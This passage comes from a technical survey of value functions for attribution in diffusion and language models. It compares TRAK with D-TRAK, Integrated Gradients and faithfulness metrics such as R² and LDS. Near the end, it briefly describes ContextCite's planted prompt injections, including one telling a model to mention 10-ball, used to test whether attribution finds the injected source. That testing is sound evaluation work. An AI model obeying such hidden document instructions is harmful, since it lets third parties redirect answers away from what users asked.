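TRAK would normally use the gradient of L_Simple, since that is the quantity it is meant to predict. Zheng and colleagues tried other functions and found several that worked better. These are the LDS percentages for newly generated images, using a model trained on two CIFAR-10 classes.

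| Gradient of | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_Simple, the squared prediction error | 5.14 | 12.05 | 15.46 |
| L_ELBO, the same error weighted to bound the likelihood | 3.49 | 3.83 | 5.80 |
| L_Square, the squared size of the prediction | 16.20 | 22.62 | 23.94 |
| L_Avg, the average of the prediction | 16.76 | 20.82 | 21.48 |

The function closest to a log-probability did worst, and two functions that don't use the true noise did best. Zheng and colleagues use the name D-TRAK for the version with L_Square. In further tests, D-TRAK also beat TRAK on faces from the CelebA dataset and paintings from ArtBench. With 100 steps, D-TRAK scored 26.5% on paintings in two styles, compared with 20.0% for TRAK. D-TRAK did better with 10 steps than TRAK did with 100.

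The quantity to predict was L_Simple in every test, and only the gradients used to predict it changed, so the results don't show that L_Square is a better value function. As a value function, L_Square would measure how much noise the network predicts in an image, whether or not that prediction is correct.

Zheng and colleagues suggest a reason for the result by comparing the two gradients:

$$\nabla L_{\text{Simple}} = \mathbb{E}\big[2(\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon)^\top \nabla\epsilon_\theta\big], \qquad \nabla L_{\text{Square}} = \mathbb{E}\big[2\,\epsilon_\theta^\top \nabla\epsilon_\theta\big]$$

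Both contain ∇ε_θ, which describes how the network's predictions depend on its weights. L_Simple multiplies it by the prediction error, and they infer that the product preserves less of that information. As evidence, they report that among a range of mixtures of the two functions, the one equivalent to L_Simple did worst. They acknowledge having no satisfactory theoretical explanation.

They also point to a similar result for classifiers. In the work that introduced TRAK, the gradient of log(e^L − 1) worked better than the gradient of the loss L, even for predicting L itself. If L is −log p, this function is the negative log-odds, log((1 − p)/p), so gradients of the log-odds predicted changes in log-probability better than gradients of log-probability did. For each image, the two gradients point in the same direction, but the log-odds gradient is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − p), so training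 images that the model already classifies confidently carry more weight.

Zheng and colleagues ran a second test that doesn't use the loss. They removed the 1,000 training images with the highest scores, retrained the model, and regenerated 60 pictures from the same seeds. The table shows the median CLIP similarity between the old and new pictures. A lower value means the removed images mattered more.

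| Dataset | Images removed by TRAK score | Images removed by D-TRAK score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two classes | 0.943 | 0.881 |
| CelebA | 0.942 | 0.896 |
| ArtBench, two styles | 0.840 | 0.769 |

Pixel distances also favoured D-TRAK, so it did better on both the likelihood-based test and the comparison of finished pictures. The two measures may still differ on which training images matter most for a particular picture, which these averages can't show.

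An analyst can also explain part of the generation process instead of the final image. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) attributes individual steps to training images, so a training image might matter for the early steps but not for the later ones. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, a version of this method reached an LDS of 12.2% on the two CIFAR-10 classes, against 15.9% for TRAK and 25.7% for D-TRAK. They expected the low score because the method explains noisy intermediate images, while their test used the final image. Nguyen makes the same distinction for diffusion models that generate text, where the target can be an intermediate state or the final output.

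A more basic limitation of using L_Simple as the value function is that it can miss changes in the model's prediction. Suppose the true noise at a pixel is 1.0 and a model trained on all the images predicts 0.9. If removing one image from training changes the prediction to 1.1, the error is the same size and the image gets no credit. Comparing the two predictions directly, as in Kong and colleagues' second formula, would detect the change. *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024) also examines the problems of applying TRAK to diffusion models, and derives a score that covers the entire generation process. It reports a higher LDS than earlier methods on CIFAR, CelebA and ArtBench.

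A more recent method needs neither gradients nor a value function. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, compare small patches of the generated picture with patches of the training images at several scales. They report results close to those of gradient-based methods, and the method also works for models whose weights are secret. But its scores measure similarity between images and don't depend on the model. If two models trained on the same data produced the same picture, each training image would get the same score for both, even if it had influenced one model's output much more than the other's.

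## Measured effects on rankings and on faithfulness scores

Under leave-one-out, the probability and the log-probability of an answer always give the same feature ranking. Nguyen tested how closely their rankings agree under Integrated Gradients, and included the raw logit as a third option.

### Three functions of the same token

He used the same model, OLMoE-1B-7B, and the same 120 questions as in his measurements of the generated prefix. He attributed each output token's logit, log-probability and probability to the input and kept everything else the same. For each pair of functions, he compared the rankings of the prompt tokens by rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical, and by overlap, which is the fraction of their top five tokens that the two rankings have in common.

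| Functions compared | Rank correlation | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Log-probability and probability agree least, sharing only about two of their top five tokens. In the same study, holding the generated prefix fixed gave a correlation of 0.63, a smaller change in the ranking than switching between log-probability and probability caused.

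The reason lies in how Integrated Gradients adds up gradients. The gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(\log p) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_i(p) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 p\,\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

A plain gradient would rank the features the same way for both functions. But p changes along the path, so the second integral gives little weight to points near the baseline, where the token is improbable, and more to points near the real input.

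The experiment covers one attribution method, one model and short answers. As in the prefix measurements, the attributions didn't add up to the change they should equal. In a separate test on 60 questions, Nguyen fixed the sub-networks to those the model chooses for the real input. With 200 steps, this reduced the median gap from 47% to 17%. Some of the disagreement in the table may therefore be numerical error. Repeating the comparison with fixed sub-networks, or on a model without sub-networks, would show how much of it is.

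Rank correlation also gives the many tokens with scores near zero as much weight as the few at the top, so noise can lower it. The top-five overlap is less sensitive to such noise but is also low. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of function can change which words an explanation highlights, but the figure of 0.47 may not apply to other models.

### Log-probability against text similarity

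Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the average log-probability with the five similarity measures in MExGen. DistilBART (306 million parameters) summarised 1,000 news articles from the XSUM dataset, and Flan-T5-Large (770 million) answered 1,000 questions about paragraphs from the SQuAD dataset. The researchers computed attributions with a linear surrogate and with a version of Shapley values that removes only neighbouring parts of the text. The table shows each measure's average rank correlation with log-probability.

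| Similarity measure | Summaries, surrogate | Summaries, Shapley | Answers, surrogate | Answers, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Entailment | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| SHAP's version of BARTScore | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| BARTScore | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

The similarity measures correlated much more strongly with one another (0.63 to 0.95) than with log-probability, so agreement between two of them is weak evidence that log-probability would agree too.

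On the summaries, BARTScore and SHAP's version agreed least with log-probability, although all three used probabilities from DistilBART. The measures differ because DistilBART's input is a new summary for BARTScore and SHAP's version, but the masked article for log-probability.

Rank correlation probably exaggerates the disagreement for the answers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also calculated the cosine similarity between the lists of scores, which depends mostly on the largest scores. The cosine similarity between log-probability and the other measures was 0.77 to 0.86 for the answers and 0.53 to 0.72 for the summaries, although the rank correlations were lower for the answers. A likely explanation is that a short factual answer depends on a few words, which get high scores from every value function, while the order of the remaining words is mostly noise.

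Both models are old and small by current standards. The version of the paper published at ACL 2025 adds experiments with Llama 3, Granite 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, but these compare attribution methods, not value functions. The correlations may not hold for today's models, which often reason before answering and write longer answers.

The comparison also leaves out probability and log-odds. Monteiro Paes and colleagues considered the product and the geometric mean of the token probabilities, but chose the average log-probability because it adjusts for length and tends to be closer to a linear function of the input.

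### Ranking by one function and testing with another

Different rankings could all be equally good, so the researchers also tested how well each one identifies influential text. They ranked the parts of an article by attribution per token, removed them from the top down until at least 20% of the tokens were gone, and recorded how much the output differed from the original. A steeper rise in the resulting graph, called a perturbation curve, means that the ranking placed influential text closer to the top.

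Measuring faithfulness also requires a value function. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the rankings from all six functions using log-probability, BERTScore and SHAP's version of BARTScore. The ranking from the function used in the test generally did best. Rankings from log-probability did well in every test, so the researchers recommend it when it is available. In the log-probability test, the ranking from BERTScore performed closest to log-probability's own, with embedding similarity not far behind.

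Matching functions tend to have an advantage, but not in every test. In an earlier version of the paper, Monteiro Paes and colleagues reported this advantage for tests with log-probability and BARTScore but not for the test with BERTScore.

Log-probability may do well in tests based on other value functions because rescoring the original output detects small effects. These models generated text by always choosing the most probable token, so a regenerated output changes only when a different token becomes the most probable. Many masks therefore produce the same text, and similarity scores don't show which of the removed parts made the original output less probable.

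The surrogate in these tests removed at most three parts of the text at a time, which usually leaves most of the evidence in a long article in place. ContextCite and SPEX remove about half of the features in a typical mask, so they more often reach the very low probabilities where the logarithm magnifies differences. The good results for log-probability in these tests don't show that it would do as well with ContextCite or SPEX.

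The attribution method can matter more than the value function. When explanations were tested using log-probability, MExGen's surrogate fitted to BERTScore sometimes outperformed SHAP's default method for text, even though SHAP's method explains the model's probabilities and the surrogate never uses them.

### The judgements of 88 practitioners

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked people which explanations seemed more faithful. They recruited machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company and kept the responses of 88. Each participant saw a news article and DistilBART's summary of it, with the article's text coloured according to the attributions. They compared explanations based on BERTScore with those based on log-probability twice, once for each attribution method.

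| Question | BERTScore | Log-probability | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| More faithful, surrogate | 54.5% | 35.2% | 10.2% |
| More faithful, Shapley | 60.2% | 34.1% | 5.7% |
| Preferred, surrogate | 62.5% | 29.5% | 8.0% |
| Preferred, Shapley | 64.8% | 31.8% | 3.4% |

Across both methods, participants rated BERTScore more faithful in 57% of judgements and log-probability more faithful in 35%. The 95% confidence interval for BERTScore's share is 50% to 65%, so the result is barely significant against an even split. This test counts "identical" answers against BERTScore, whose share is 62% without them. But the interval's width suggests that the researchers treated the 176 judgements as independent. Each person made two about the same article, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

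The participants could only check whether the coloured passages looked like a plausible source for the summary, because they couldn't see how the summary's probability changed when parts of the article were missing. This may favour BERTScore, which rewards passages that keep the new summary's wording close to the original's. The researchers acknowledge that the study measures perceived faithfulness and that their automated tests measure faithfulness more directly. The study is useful for choosing explanations to show to readers, but it is weak evidence about which passages influenced the model.

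### R² depends on the scale

Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues measure faithfulness by R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \big(\hat v(S) - v(S)\big)^2}{\sum_S \big(v(S) - \bar v\big)^2}$$

Here v̂(S) is the value that an explanation predicts, and v̄ is the average of v over all masks. Kang and colleagues estimate R² from 10,000 random masks per input, and Butler and colleagues use 1,000.

Shifting or rescaling v leaves the R² of a least-squares surrogate unchanged, but a nonlinear transformation, such as a logarithm, changes the relative sizes of the errors. The first column below gives R² for the best linear surrogate in the running example with sentences A, B and C. The second gives R² after converting the surrogate's predictions back into probabilities and comparing them with the real ones.

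| Surrogate fitted to | R² on its own scale | R² as probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Log-probability | 0.87 | −0.95 |
| Log-odds | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Perplexity | 0.72 | Impossible |

The log-odds surrogate ranks first and the probability surrogate third when each is scored on its own scale, but the order reverses when they are scored as predictions of probability. The log-probability surrogate does worse than predicting the average every time, mainly because some of its predictions correspond to probabilities above 1. The perplexity surrogate predicts some negative perplexities, which don't correspond to any probability.

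An R² of 0.90 for log-odds in one paper and 0.83 for probability in another shows that the sentences' effects come closer to adding up on the log-odds scale, not that the first explanation is better.

### Comparing ranks instead of sizes

*ContextCite* avoids this problem by using the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Zheng and colleagues used for training images. Here, LDS is the rank correlation, over random masks, between the summed attributions of the unmasked sources and the actual probability of the response.

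Log p, log-odds and every other increasing function of p preserve the order of the actual probabilities, so the LDS can test attributions fitted to p or any of these functions by the same standard. Over all eight masks in the running example, Shapley values score 0.94 when computed from probability and 0.96 when computed from log-probability, log-odds or negative perplexity.

The values computed from probability rank A alone above B alone, although the answer is more likely with B. The other sets of values rank B and C together above A and C together, although the answer is twice as likely with A and C. Readers cannot see either mistake if the LDS is reported without the individual masks.

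Because the LDS uses ranks, it ignores the size of effects. It may still be perfect when an explanation predicts that removing a source halves the odds but the removal actually divides them by a thousand. The LDS also treats value functions as equivalent only when they are increasing functions of the same p. Log-probability can order the masks differently from a logit difference or text similarity.

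### Removal scores and an arbitrary zero

The second measure in the SPEX and ProxySPEX papers is the relative change in v after the removal of a set R of influential features:

$$\text{removal score} = \frac{|v(D) - v(D \setminus R)|}{|v(D)|}$$

Removing sentence C from the running example lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.05. Sentence C's removal score depends heavily on the value function. The last column divides the change by v(D) − v(∅), the total effect of all three sentences, instead of by v(D).

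| Value function | v(D) | v without C | Removal score | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Log-odds | 2.20 | −2.94 | 2.3 | 0.56 |
| Perplexity | 1.05 | 4.47 | 3.2 | 0.11 |
| Log-probability | −0.11 | −3.00 | 27 | 0.42 |
| Log-perplexity | 0.05 | 1.50 | 27 | 0.42 |

Dividing by v(D) makes sense only if zero has a meaning on the scale. A probability of zero means the model never gives the answer, so a score of 0.94 means 94% of the answer's probability is lost. Log-probability and log-perplexity are zero when the answer is certain, which is why their scores are so large. Log-odds are zero at a probability of one half. If the probability with all three sentences were 0.51 instead of 0.9, removing C would give a log-odds score of about 75.

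A raw logit has no meaningful zero. In the two papers' sentiment experiments, v(D) may be close to zero for a review that mixes praise and criticism. The removal score will then be high even if the removed words have an ordinary effect.

After dividing by the total effect, adding a constant to v no longer changes the score, but nonlinear transformations of v still do. C's share of the total effect ranges from 0.11 to 0.95 depending on the value function, so an average score based on perplexity can't be compared with one based on probability.

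### The top-k log-probability drop

*ContextCite* leaves the change undivided. Its top-k log-probability drop removes the k sources with the highest attributions and subtracts the new log-probability from the original:

$$\text{drop}_k = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x_{D \setminus R_k})$$

R_k contains the k highest-scoring sources. The paper reports the drop for k = 1, 3 and 5, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, with Llama 3 8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini. It calculates the drop separately for each sentence of a response and then averages the results.

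For a single output and a fixed k, the same attribution scores best whether the drop is measured in p, log p or log-odds, because the best score always goes to the attribution whose removals leave the answer least likely. With k = 2 in the running example, removing the top two by Shapley values computed from probability (C and A) leaves the answer with a probability of 0.05. Removing the top two by Shapley values computed from log-probability (C and B) leaves it with 0.001, so the log-probability attribution scores better even when the drop is measured in probability.

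A test that keeps the top two sentences and removes the rest gives the opposite result. Keeping C and A leaves a probability of 0.8, while keeping C and B leaves 0.4. Neither test alone is enough to determine whether A or B should rank second.

The scale matters again when averaging over outputs. Suppose two methods each remove one source from two prompts, and the original answer to each prompt has a probability of 0.9.

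| | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Probability left for the first answer | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Probability left for the second answer | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Average drop in log-probability | 3.46 | 2.54 |
| Average drop in probability | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The first method has the higher average in log-probability because it does better on one prompt, where both methods make the answer very unlikely. The second method has the higher average in probability because it changes the answer's probability by a large amount on both prompts.

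### Testing an attribution with its own value function

Many faithfulness tests measure the same quantity that an attribution method was designed to explain. In the extreme case, no other method can score higher. Leave-one-out scores each source by the drop that removing it causes, so its top source always gives the largest drop when only one source is removed (k = 1). *ContextCite* calls leave-one-out an "oracle" for this case.

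R² has a similar bias. Among additive explanations, a least-squares surrogate that weights all masks equally has the highest possible R² over those masks, because it minimises the same squared error. In the running example, the surrogate for log-probability reaches 0.87, while the Shapley values for the same function reach 0.80 if the predictions start from v(∅). Butler and colleagues chose LASSO as their baseline because SHAP had been much less faithful in the SPEX experiments, with an R² below zero. But LASSO minimises nearly the same error that R² measures, on similar masks. Testing on fresh masks doesn't remove this advantage, though it does prevent a method from scoring higher by overfitting the masks it was fitted to.

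Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked Granite 3.3 to rank the parts of an article by their importance to the summary it had written, and compared its ranking with the surrogate's. Only the surrogate had been fitted to the test. The figures are areas under the perturbation curve, and higher is better.

| Articles | Function fitted and tested | Surrogate | Model's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | Log-probability | 18.9 | 9.5 |
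| XSUM | BARTScore | 15.4 | 12.4 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Log-probability | 17.3 | 7.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | BARTScore | 11.9 | 8.9 |

The surrogate's area is at least twice as large as that of the model's own ranking with log-probability, but only 24% to 34% larger with BARTScore. It is larger in every comparison, which is reasonable evidence that the model's own ranking is worse. The size of the gap depends on the value function, and some of it comes from fitting the surrogate to the same function used in the test.

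Nguyen argues that an evaluation should match the question. A test should alter only the features that are eligible for credit, hold fixed everything else that the explanation holds fixed, and measure the same score that the explanation uses. This is a good argument when comparing methods that explain the same function. In that case, the surrogate's higher R² is a real advantage over Shapley values for someone who wants to predict that function under random masks.

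However, a matched test can't show that the value function was worth explaining. An analyst could use the number of words in a regenerated answer as the value function and get an R² of 1. The explanation would predict the answer's length without showing why the model named one woman rather than another.

Performance on one kind of test is also a poor predictor of performance on another. In Nguyen's experiments, Integrated Gradients' attributions were far from adding up correctly, yet its rankings beat random ones for 91% of output tokens when he removed the top-ranked features and for 78% when he revealed them. The size of the error in the sum correlated only weakly with the rankings' advantage over random ones (−0.26 and −0.22).

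One way to avoid circularity in evaluating an attribution method is to plant a cause and check whether the method finds it. *ContextCite* does this with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document that change the model's answer. Its method gave the injected text the highest score more than 95% of the time, both for handwritten injections and for those created by an optimisation algorithm. Some of the test sets were small, with 20 handwritten and 22 optimised injections for Phi-3-mini.

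A failure in the handwritten set shows that the value function can matter even here. The injected sentence told the model to mention 10-ball, a form of pool, in an answer about a pool player. The model added the mention but took most of the answer from the rest of the article, and the injection wasn't the top source. Scoring only "10-ball" would probably have found the injection more easily than scoring the whole answer.

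Kang and colleagues use human annotations as another outside standard. For HotpotQA, they measure the share of sentences in the strongest interactions that annotators marked as necessary for the answer. This share doesn't depend on the scale of v, but a model may answer from memory or from a sentence the annotators didn't mark. A planted injection is a better standard because the analyst can remove it and confirm that the answer changes. Running several value functions on the same injections, with the same attribution method and masks, would compare them without favoring one by also using it as the test.
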